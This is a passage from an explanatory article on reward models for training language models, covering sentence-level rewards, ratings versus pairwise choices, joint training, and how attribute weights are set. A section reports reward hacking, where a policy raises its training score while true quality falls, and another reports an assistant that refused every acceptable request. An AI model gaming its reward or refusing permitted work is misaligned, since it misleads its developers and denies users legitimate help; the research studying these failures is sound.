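*Copying Is Not Grounding* addressed this by giving no credit to a sentence if the model had copied it, or if it was so empty that the question alone supported it. With these rules, models copied less than before training and made fewer errors. Crediting sentences individually also helped reduce errors. When training kept the same rules but gave every sentence in an answer the same credit, Qwen3.5-9B's average error rate rose from 2.9% to about 4.0%, although it also wrote slightly more supported sentences of its own. These comparisons mostly rest on one training run per version, so small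 differences may not replicate.

Wu and colleagues ran into a similar problem in 2023. Their factual reward model often misjudged sentences that paraphrased the passages instead of copying them, and their policy copied heavily when nothing penalised irrelevance. Localising a reward helps training credit the right sentence, but it can't correct an attribute that the developer has defined too loosely.

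A localised reward also has to change how the policy receives credit, not only how the reward model learns. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) describes a reward model that scores short segments of text. When this model gave only one reward at the end of each response, the policy did slightly worse than with an ordinary whole-response reward model.

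Scoring many segments can be expensive. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) calculate that even a short training run could need 24,000 sentence checks. They replaced the checker with a count of how often a sentence's subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. In a sample of 700 sentences, 24% were correct when the count was zero and 81% when it was at least 20. Training with a small reward based on this count and a reward for a correct final answer improved accuracy for all six models on all five main tests. The final-answer reward alone could have produced some of that gain. The count is also biased, since true sentences about obscure people tend to score badly.

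### Whether people need to mark the text

A developer can get sentence scores without asking anyone to mark sentences. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes a reward model that scores each sentence, combines the scores into one for the response, and learns from ordinary choices between whole responses. It beat a whole-response reward model by an average of 2.7% on RewardBench. The sentence scores can show which sentence lowered a response's score, but not whether that sentence was false, rude or repetitive.

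CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested human marks on longer responses from Llama-3.1-8B. Annotators highlighted text they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better of two responses. The whole task averaged 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a choice alone, probably because reading was most of the work.

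The team used the marks to produce better preference pairs instead of numerical rewards. Llama rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the team paired each new version, as the preferred response, with the version before it. Human judges then compared models trained on different kinds of pairs. With 277 pairs each, the model trained on these edits had an Elo rating of 1620 (a score based on wins and losses), compared with 1465 for the model trained on annotators' choices between ordinary responses. Using all 1,303 edits raised the rating to 1634. Its 169-point lead over the model trained on ordinary responses corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, but the confidence interval runs from barely over half to about 81%.

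This result doesn't separate the effect of marking locations from the effects of the annotators' reasons and the rewriting itself. The experiment didn't test Llama revising its responses without human marks, so some of the gain might have been possible without the annotators.

The annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all on exactly which text to highlight or why. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the different highlights don't necessarily show disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every strength and weakness and might have endorsed each other's marks. That is plausible, but it limits how the marks can be used. Wu and colleagues told workers to find every error, so their reward models could treat unmarked text as correct. If annotators mark only what stands out, a reward model trained the same way would learn to treat many flawed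 sentences as correct.

Li, He and colleagues (2024) avoided such gaps in *2D-DPO* by scoring every sentence on several criteria. They report that training on scores split by both sentence and criterion worked better than training on one overall score or on scores split by only one of the two. The 2023 experiment lacked these comparisons, but *2D-DPO* trains the policy directly on preferences, without reinforcement learning, so its results may not carry over to Fine-Grained RLHF.

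## Training reward models on attribute scores and on overall choices

The Fine-Grained RLHF experiment compared marked errors with overall preferences, but workers produced the two kinds of label in different tasks and partly on different answers. A closer comparison needs both kinds of label on the same responses. HelpSteer2 has both because its raters scored each of two responses on five scales and then chose between them. In 2024, Wang and colleagues used this data to train reward models on the ratings, on the choices, and on both.

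### One output or five

All of these reward models started from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When it has read a prompt and a response, its internal state at the last token is a long list of numbers, $h$, that represents the whole text. A new final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A reward model fitted to choices has one set of weights, $w$, and a model fitted to ratings has one for each of the five scales:

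$$r = w^\top h \qquad\qquad \hat{s}_k = w_k^\top h, \quad k = 1, \dots, 5$$

Reward models that predict overall choices are trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and those that predict attribute scores are trained with squared error. Training also adjusts the underlying language model, so the two kinds differ in their representations as well as their final layers.

With predicted ratings, a developer can discard every response whose correctness is below 3. Bradley-Terry scores are only relative, so they can rank ten answers to one prompt but can't supply a cutoff that works across prompts. The best model in this project gave the responses in one benchmark scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A Bradley-Terry model is more convenient for reinforcement learning, because it gives each response a single score and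 there are no separate ratings to combine.

### Scores on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, whose 2,985 comparisons fall into four categories. The overall score is the average of the four category scores. One category, Chat-Hard, pairs good answers with very good ones, and the team considers it the closest to what its raters were doing.

| Labels | Loss | Overall | Chat-Hard |
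|---|---|---|---|
| Five ratings | Squared error | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpfulness rating only | Squared error | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Choices | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Choices | Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Choices | Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness rating, then choices | Scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| The same, after extrapolation | Scaled Bradley-Terry | 94.1 | 85.7 |

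These scores were very good at the time. The last model led a public ranking of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

Wang and colleagues concluded that it matters little whether a developer collects ratings or choices, as long as the training uses all the information in the labels. The similar scores of the models trained on helpfulness ratings (93.0) and scaled choices (92.7) support this. The model trained on choices also had less data, only about two-thirds of the prompts, because the team had dropped pairs without a clear winner.

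### The scaled loss

The margin and scaled losses both take account of the strength of the rater's preference, $m$, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m) \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Scaling has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. The two losses differ in their gradients, which determine how strongly a training step pushes the two scores apart.

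| Current gap (chosen minus rejected) | Rater's strength | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (right order) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| +3 (right order) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| −3 (wrong order) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 (wrong order) | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The gradient of the margin loss with respect to the reward gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a badly misordered pair produces almost the same update whether the rater's preference was slight or strong. Much of the training signal goes to widening gaps that are already in the right direction. The scaled loss puts most of its weight on strong preferences that the model has backwards. Wang and colleagues add that raters probably make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so the scaled loss also gives less weight to the noisier labels.

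The scaling assumes that "much better" deserves exactly three times the weight of "slightly better". That ratio comes from the numbers on the form, and nothing about the raters' judgments implies it.

### Attributes against overall judgments

Helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is itself an overall judgment, so the experiment compared three kinds of label: a set of ratings that includes an overall one, an overall rating alone, and an overall choice. The reward model scored slightly higher when trained on helpfulness alone (93.0) than on all five attributes (92.4). This was the only step that changed which qualities the labels covered, and both models learned from the overall rating. No model learned only from correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and no rater compared two responses on a single attribute.

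The five-attribute model didn't score higher overall than the helpfulness model, even though the team chose the weights for combining its outputs on RewardBench itself. They tried every set of weights between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations, and kept the one that scored best. One of those combinations ignored everything except helpfulness. On Chat-Hard, though, the five-attribute model beat the helpfulness model by 1.3 points, and only the models trained on both kinds of label did better.

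#### Raters who had already scored the responses

Each rater filled in the five scales before choosing. A rater who had just given one response 4 for helpfulness and the other 2 was unlikely to choose the lower-scored one. This fits the correlation of 0.90, mentioned earlier, between preferences and differences in helpfulness. When raters strongly preferred one response, the helpfulness scores differed by three or four points in 93.4% of cases.

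The instructions also tied the choices to attributes. Raters had to prioritize instruction-following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and to use "slightly better" only if the responses didn't differ on the first two. They weren't simply choosing the answer they liked. People who had never seen the scales might have chosen differently, and a reward model trained on their choices might have scored higher or lower than 92.7.

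However, the overall choices didn't always match the helpfulness ratings. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs rated equally helpful, and 7.4% of pairs ended with no overall preference even though the helpfulness scores differed by a point or more.

#### The size of the gaps

At 93% accuracy on 2,985 comparisons, a score has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The true standard error is probably a little higher, because small categories count as much as large ones. The difference between two models' scores can be more precise than either score, since both models judge the same comparisons. If exactly one model were right on 5% of the comparisons, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 points.

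By this measure, the 0.3-point difference between the helpfulness rating and the scaled choices is meaningless, and the 0.6-point difference between using one rating and using five has little meaning. The 1.2-point difference between the ordinary and the scaled loss is harder to dismiss.

Besides chance in the choice of test questions, the way the models were selected adds error. For each row, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and up to four saved versions of the model, then reported whichever did best on RewardBench. This raises every score somewhat, and by different amounts. After learning that 42 prompts overlapped with RewardBench, the team removed them and retrained the model that had scored 93.7, and it then scored 93.3. They concluded that the overlap hardly mattered, which is reasonable, since the responses to those prompts were different. But in that case, a change to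 0.4% of the prompts moved the score by more than the gap between ratings and choices.

RewardBench has biases too. The model that scored 94.1 was 5.7 points below Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on Chat-Hard. Wang and colleagues found that the two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the parts where people had decided the right answer, but their model scored 10.8 to 19.2 points lower where GPT-4 had decided it. The Skywork model's training data included GPT-4's judgments.

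### Ratings first, then choices

The team got its best results by training a model first on the helpfulness rating and then, with a different loss, on the overall choices. In the second stage, the scaled loss raised the model's score from 93.0 to 93.7, while the ordinary and margin losses gave no improvement. Extrapolation, which extends the change in the model's parameters between the two stages, added another 0.4 points. The team chose an extrapolation factor of 1.52 after trying nearly 30 values.

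When the second stage used pairs derived from the HelpSteer2 ratings instead of the raters' choices, the score was 92.9, no better than before that stage. The improvement therefore seems to come from information in the choices that the ratings lacked, though the gap of 0.8 points is again not large. The choices may have captured finer distinctions because raters compared responses directly, or they may have benefited from the extra thought raters gave each pair after scoring it.

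Training in the reverse order, on choices first and helpfulness ratings second, gave a score of 92.2, lower than training on the ratings alone. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the Bradley-Terry scores from the first stage were as low as −35, so the model started the second stage with very large errors in predicting ratings between 0 and 4.

The choices had a clearer advantage when the team trained an assistant directly on pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers with a reference model's and scores are corrected for length, the assistant's score rose from 38.1 to 40.4 after training on the raters' choices, but fell to 32.6 when it was trained instead on pairs derived from helpfulness ratings. The gap between the two results is more than three standard errors. On Arena Hard,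 a set of 500 difficult requests, the score fell from 55.7 to 52.8 with the choices and to 47.7 with the pairs derived from ratings. Choices and helpfulness ratings both record an overall judgment, so these results favour asking for a choice over inferring one, but they don't test the value of attribute ratings.

Training on the raters' written explanations of their choices didn't help. A model that learned to write an explanation and then name the better response scored 88.1, while one that learned only to name the better response scored 90.0. The explanations were free-form and there were only about 6,600 tasks, so more structured explanations might have worked better.

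### Training both outputs in one model

Training in sequence runs the risk that the second stage undoes some of the first. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained both kinds of output at once. Their design, called SMORM, puts two final layers on the same language model, one with a single output for choices and one with an output for each attribute. The loss is the sum of the two usual losses:

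$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \sum_k (\hat{s}_k - s_k)^2$$

The choices and the ratings can come from different datasets, which is useful because choices are much easier to find in large numbers. After training, a developer can use the single output, the average of the attribute outputs, or the average of both.

#### The mathematical argument

Zhang and colleagues prove two results about this design. One is that the average attribute score, $r_m$, can't fall too far below the single score, $r_s$:

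$$r_m \ge c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

The main condition is that attribute scores, taken together, tend not to fall as responses become more like the chosen ones. This is plausible for most attributes. The constant $c$ depends on how strong this tendency is, and $\varepsilon$ allows for error.

This result is weaker than it appears. The proof assumes that the representations are bounded, which also bounds every score, so the inequality would hold for almost any two outputs if $\varepsilon$ were large enough. It is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small. For example, if $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, a response with a single score of 4 must have an attribute average of at least 1, and a response with a single score of 2 must have one of at least 0. Their actual averages could still be 1.2 and 1.5, so the response with the higher single score would have the lower attribute average.

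The other, more useful result is that, with enough data, joint training gives both outputs a lower expected squared error than training either alone, because choices and ratings are both evidence about the same underlying parameters, and more evidence leaves less uncertainty. The output with the weaker data improves much more. For example, if there is one parameter, and the choices carry 4 units of information about it and the ratings carry 1, the variance of the estimate is 1/4 from the choices alone, 1 from the ratings alone, and 1/5 from both.

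Lower squared error on the scores also limits errors in predicted preferences. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most 1/4, so if both scores are within 0.2 of their true values, the gap between them is off by at most 0.4 and the predicted probability by at most 0.1. The model could still rank two responses in the wrong order if their true scores are nearly equal.

The theorem assumes that one representation is right for both tasks. It doesn't cover the case where raters who score attributes and raters who choose between responses want different things. In that case, adding one group's labels could move the model away from what the other group wants.

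#### The experiments

The table gives RewardBench scores for small models. The overall choices came from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of pairwise preferences, and the attribute ratings came from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

| Base model | Choices | Ratings | Single output: alone | Single output: joint | Attributes: alone | Attributes: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
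| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training improved both outputs every time, and the attribute outputs gained more, as expected from the one-parameter case. But each joint model learned from two datasets and each separate model from only one, so some of the gain could come from more data of any kind.

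A smaller experiment removes most of that problem. Zhang and colleagues added up each response's attribute ratings, treated the response with the higher total as the chosen one, and trained the joint model on these choices together with the original ratings. With Llama-3.2-3B, the attribute score still rose from 51.3 to 56.8 on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 on UltraFeedback. Comparing responses during training therefore seems to help even without new judgments. Both starting scores are close to chance, though, so a stronger model might not gain as much. The 70-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues started from had little trouble learning from the same HelpSteer2 ratings.

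Other results in the paper are less impressive than they sound. The joint model's single output beat the best competing method by 0.3 to 1.5 points, but the standard error at these accuracies is around 0.7 or more. Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same ratings, but the scores were 89.0 and 88.8, and the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 choices. The 2024 score of 92.4 came from a newer 70-billion-parameter model trained on those ratings.

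#### Resistance to reward hacking

A reward model has to remain reliable while a policy is trained to maximise its score, and accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't test this. Zhang and colleagues expected attribute ratings to help because a simple trick would be less likely to raise several scores at once. They trained small policies against each reward model and scored the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They also tested picking the best of up to 405 responses.

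With an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the gold score rose slowly and then fell while the score used in training kept rising, the usual sign of reward hacking. With SMORM, both scores kept rising, even when the policy's prompts came from a different source than the reward model's data. For one of those tests, the team used ratings only for responses already in the choice data, so the benefit must have come from the extra labels or the joint training, not from extra responses.

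The single output of the joint model worked about as well as the average of both outputs. If this holds more widely, a developer could use attribute ratings to shape the reward model without deciding how to weight them. Training two separate models and averaging their scores was less reliable. It helped in reinforcement learning, but when the team picked the best of many responses, the weak attribute model made the results worse than those from the choice model alone.

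The gold model weakens this evidence because it was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection of overall preferences. Its scores can reveal a policy drifting away from those preferences, but not one exploiting a flaw they share. With the larger Mistral reward model and unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model also showed no clear reward hacking, although SMORM did better.

### Attributes inside a single-output model

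A reward model that learns only from overall choices may still represent attributes such as correctness and harmlessness internally, since it would need some of that information to predict the choices. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Preference Representations* with a benchmark called MRMBench. They froze existing reward models and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read one attribute at a time from the representation $h$. The labels came from HelpSteer and, for harmlessness, a safety dataset. The probe chose between two labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", in the easier version of the benchmark and among three in the harder version.

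On average, reward models scored higher than the chat models they were built on. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.2% on the easier version and 62.0% on the harder one, while GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model built on it, scored 79.6% and 67.0%. No reward model ranked near the top on every attribute. Huo and colleagues conclude that preference training captures human preferences but has trouble capturing all the dimensions at once.

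The scores for individual attributes make the first part of that conclusion doubtful. The table adds RM-Gemma-2B, a much smaller reward model.

| Attribute (easier version) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
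| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

Outside harmlessness, the small model matched or beat the large one on four attributes out of five. This is more likely because some probes predicted the same label for every response than because the small model was that good at judging responses. Five reward models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if 90.9% of the test responses were labeled "basic" and all five probes always predicted that label. If so, the chat model's 89.1% is worse than always predicting "basic", and the rise to 91.1% is almost no evidence of what the reward-model training added.

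The gain on harmlessness was 10.5 points on the easier version and 11.7 on the harder one, which is much too large to explain this way. These results are weak evidence in either direction for the other attributes.

Even a successful probe shows only that $h$ contains the information. Suppose $h$ contained just two numbers, one for correctness and one for verbosity, and the reward equaled the first. A probe could recover verbosity perfectly, but changing that number would not affect the reward.

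Huo and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's probe scores predict the quality of the assistant trained with it. They trained ten reward models, one for each combination of two base models and five amounts of preference data, and used each to train the same policy. The correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8 for every attribute. But more preference data would tend to improve both, even if the representation of attributes had no effect on the win rate.

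A more direct test used the representations during training. The team grouped labeled responses into clusters for each attribute and measured how far each new response was from the nearest cluster. If it was too far, they treated its reward as unreliable and left the response out of the update. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% for discarding the same number of responses at random. These win rates come from a single training run, but the comparison with random discarding makes it more credible that the clusters identified unreliable rewards.

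### Later models trained on choices

By 2025, NVIDIA's researchers considered RewardBench no longer useful for the strongest models. The best scored above 95%, and some questions contained unintended clues, such as different formatting for right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues switched to two harder tests. The wrong answers in RM-Bench are good answers with errors inserted, sometimes by changing a single word. JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify the correct answer to questions about knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The 2024 model that had scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored 70.7 on RM-Bench and 66.9 on JudgeBench.

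| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, HelpSteer2 choices | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, HelpSteer3 choices in English | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, HelpSteer3 multilingual choices | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Written critique, then a score (all HelpSteer3 choices) | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| The same, averaged over 32 critiques | 84.0 | 78.6 |

The models in the first three rows share a base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so comparing them isolates the effect of the data fairly well. All the models in the table learned from choices, so these results don't extend the 2024 comparison between ratings and choices.

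The models that write a critique before scoring did better, although learning to write explanations had lowered accuracy in 2024. The newer models learned through reinforcement learning which critiques led to good scores, instead of copying what raters had written. They also started from a model already trained to reason, after an attempt with the ordinary Llama model failed. Each judgment takes more than 100 times as much computation as a Bradley-Terry score, which makes these models hard to use in reinforcement learning.

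RM-Bench also tests whether a reward model scores a wrong answer higher because of its style. When both answers were concise, the English model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, this rate dropped to 59.8%. The multilingual model's rate dropped less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. If a reward model has a single output, a developer can discover a preference for length only by testing for it. Adding a separate verbosity output wouldn't necessarily remove the preference, since length could also bias the correctness output.

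A more accurate reward model didn't always produce a better assistant. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three of these reward models and tested the results on Arena Hard, where Llama had scored 62.4 before this training.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | Assistant's score on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, 2025 | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| English, 2025 | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| The 2024 model | 70.7 | 80.7 |

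The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three assistants. The prompts may partly explain this, since each assistant trained on prompts from its own reward model's data, and the multilingual prompts were not in English. Arena Hard's use of a language model to compare answers may also have contributed. Language model judges tend to favour longer answers, so an assistant trained with a reward model that also favoured them could have had an advantage.

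## Where the weights come from

To turn separate attribute scores into one reward, a developer needs weights, usually for a weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is a response's score on attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is that attribute's weight. The weights can be set by the developer or the user, learned by fitting them to rankings of whole responses, or computed by a network for each prompt.

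### Putting the scores on one scale

Equal weights don't give two attributes equal influence if one score varies more than the other. In HelpSteer2, correctness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27 and coherence ratings 0.65. Suppose a developer gives both attributes a weight of 1, and response A scores 4 for correctness and 3 for coherence while response B scores 3 and 4. They tie at 7. If the developer first divides each score by its standard deviation, B wins by about 8.5 to 7.8, because one point is a larger difference relative to the spread of coherence scores than to the spread of correctness scores.

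An attribute's influence on the ranking is roughly its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. Correctness has about twice the influence of coherence when the raw scores are used, but the two have equal influence after the division.

Dividing the scores is sometimes a bad choice. If coherence varies little because nearly every response is coherent, a developer may be happy for it to have little influence. A developer who has decided that one point of correctness is worth two points of coherence should not divide the scores, because that would change the ratio.

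The same problem comes up during reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. Each response gets credit equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a developer adds two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10 before this step, the total has a standard deviation of about 10, and dividing by it shrinks the smaller reward to about a tenth of its size. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes this effect. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured it for two rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. When the team added the rewards before normalizing them, one outweighed the other in the training signal by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered.

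Adding rewards before normalising them also loses information. Suppose two responses each pass or fail two tests. If one response passes a single test and the other passes none, the totals are 1 and 0, and GRPO gives credits of +1 and −1. If the first response passes both tests, the totals are 2 and 0, but the credits are still +1 and −1. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, which gives +1 and −1 in the first case and +2 and −2 in the second. But this can magnify trivial differences. Correctness scores that run from 3.0 to 3.1 within a group produce credits as large as scores that run from 0 to 4.

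Normalising doesn't prevent double counting either. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards reinforce each other even after standardisation. A developer might standardise HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores, whose correlation is 0.943, add a third standardised attribute unrelated to either, and weight all three equally. Helpfulness would then have a covariance of 1.943 with the total, compared with 1 for the third attribute, so the quality the first two scores share would count almost twice.

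### Weights set by the developer

The simplest source of weights is the developer's own judgment, often helped by a search. For the first HelpSteer2 reward models, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA looked for the weights that worked best on RewardBench. They did this for two models trained on the same ratings, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 340 billion. (The paper prints the larger model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", evidently meaning 0.3.)

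| Attribute | Weight, 70B model | Weight, 340B model | Standard deviation of ratings | 70B weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

The last column is approximate because a reward model's predictions don't vary exactly as much as the ratings do. It still shows that correctness has about 3.5 times the influence of coherence, although its weight is less than twice as large.

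Verbosity has a negative weight, so a wordier response scores lower unless it rates higher on another scale. In the guidelines' example of a yes-or-no question, the bare "No" has ratings of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 on the five scales, in the order of the table, and the full sentence has 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. With the 70B weights, "No" scores 7.6 and the full sentence scores 6.7. If the weight on verbosity were +0.40, the full sentence would score higher, at 8.3 to 7.6.

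The weight on complexity is harder to justify. One extra point for complexity raises a response's score more than one extra point for coherence, so specialist vocabulary counts for more than clarity. Probably nobody at NVIDIA believed it should. The weight came out of the search because it helped to pick the right answers on RewardBench, perhaps because complex language tends to accompany expertise in those responses.

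The two models' weights also differ, although the raters and the benchmark were the same. Helpfulness has 81% of the weight of correctness in one model and 41% in the other. These two scales are so closely correlated that dividing the weight differently between them hardly affects the ranking. But if the weights reflected only what people value, they wouldn't depend on the size of the reward model. A search for the best weights also compensates for whatever each model predicts badly.

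When the team used the 70B model to train assistants, it dropped complexity and verbosity and kept the other three weights:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

For one assistant, the team generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and used the responses with the highest and lowest goodness as a preference pair. For another, it used goodness as the reward in reinforcement learning, after subtracting the mean for the HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by the standard deviation. This preserves the attributes' relative influence but changes the size of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

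These five weights are published, and anyone with the reward model can try others, but outsiders can't find a reason for any particular number. The people who assembled RewardBench made part of the value judgment when they decided which responses were right and how many examples of each kind to include. A benchmark with more questions about concise writing might have produced a larger penalty on verbosity.

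Developers can also change the weights during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a method that starts with the developer's weights and lowers those of attributes on which the policy already scores well. This focuses training on attributes with room for improvement, but it also replaces the weights the developer chose. Even modest changes in weights can produce a different assistant, as Wu and colleagues found when they varied the weight on relevance.

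### Weights fitted to rankings of whole responses

If a developer can rank whole responses, a program can find weights that reproduce the ranking, so the developer doesn't have to choose them directly. OpenAI's method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* works this way.

The team began with a written policy for requests involving erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice or self-harm. For each request, the policy specifies a firm refusal, a more sympathetic refusal, or compliance. The team then took the grader model's probability that each proposition, such as "contains judgmental language", was true of a response. They also combined these probabilities into five classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". The probabilities and classes together give about 20 numbers per response, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$.

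The total reward adds a weighted sum of these numbers to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \phi_i$$

To fit the weights, the team had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response containing the disallowed content. The written policy determined their order. The program then minimised a hinge loss over pairs in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$:

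$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

The loss is zero when the total for $a$ is at least 1 higher than the total for the other response. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives a perfect refusal 0.2 and a judgmental one 0.5, and the grader puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. If this is the only proposition and its weight is −1, the totals are 0.1 and −0.4. The perfect refusal scores higher, but only by 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. A weight of −1.625 would widen the gap to 1 and bring the loss to zero.

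If the ordinary reward model had already put the perfect refusal ahead by 1, a weight of zero would have been enough. A fitted weight therefore measures how much correction this particular reward model needs, not how bad OpenAI considers judgmental language. A team that changes the reward model has to fit the weights again, but this takes only a couple of minutes on a laptop and about 300 prompts per category. Fitting also solves the scale problem, because it produces weights of the right size for the scores.

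#### Fitted and hand-set weights

OpenAI's team also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave the five classes equally spaced values, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content, with two middle classes tied. They then trained a second assistant with all of these values multiplied by 10. The table shows the results for medium-sized models, along with a model trained on human safety ratings. (Two column headings in the paper's appendix seem to have been swapped, so the figures here follow its text.)

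| Source of the safety reward | No disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety ratings | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

Multiplying the weights by 10 keeps the classes in the same proportions but makes them count for more against the ordinary reward model. The resulting assistant produced less disallowed content but refused more acceptable requests. The fitted weights gave the best balance of the two, although they also used the individual propositions, which the hand-set weights didn't. Given standard errors of one to two points, the fitted weights and the first set of hand-set weights were close on everything except style.

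Nobody set the weights explicitly in the human ratings, which made a problem harder to find than a bad weight in a formula would have been. OpenAI's first model trained on these ratings refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. Only a third of the acceptable prompts had a refusal among their low-rated responses, so the reward model had few examples showing that refusing could be wrong. The team added refusals to the data and retrained, and the table shows the corrected model.

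#### Whose ranking it is

The responses used to fit these weights were ranked according to OpenAI's policy, not by human raters, so whoever wrote the policy made the value judgment. People's overall choices enter through $R_{\text{rm}}$, which was trained on comparisons where raters considered only helpfulness.

OpenAI released its code and example data, so outsiders can repeat the fit and see how changing the policy would change the weights. But the published policy is a simplified example that the paper says doesn't reflect any real one, so outsiders can learn much less about the values OpenAI actually applies than about its method. The paper also assumes that the relevant people have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, without describing how they should do so.

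### Weights that change with the prompt

Fixed weights give harmlessness the same importance for a question about explosives, where it should probably dominate, as for a question about algebra, where it hardly matters. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights vary with the prompt.

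#### The regression stage

ArmoRM starts from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that another team had trained on overall choices. Its developers froze that model and added a linear layer that predicts 19 attribute scores from the model's internal representation. The ratings used to train the layer came from eight datasets, including HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and a safety dataset called BeaverTails. Since no response had all 19 ratings, the training loss skipped the missing ones.

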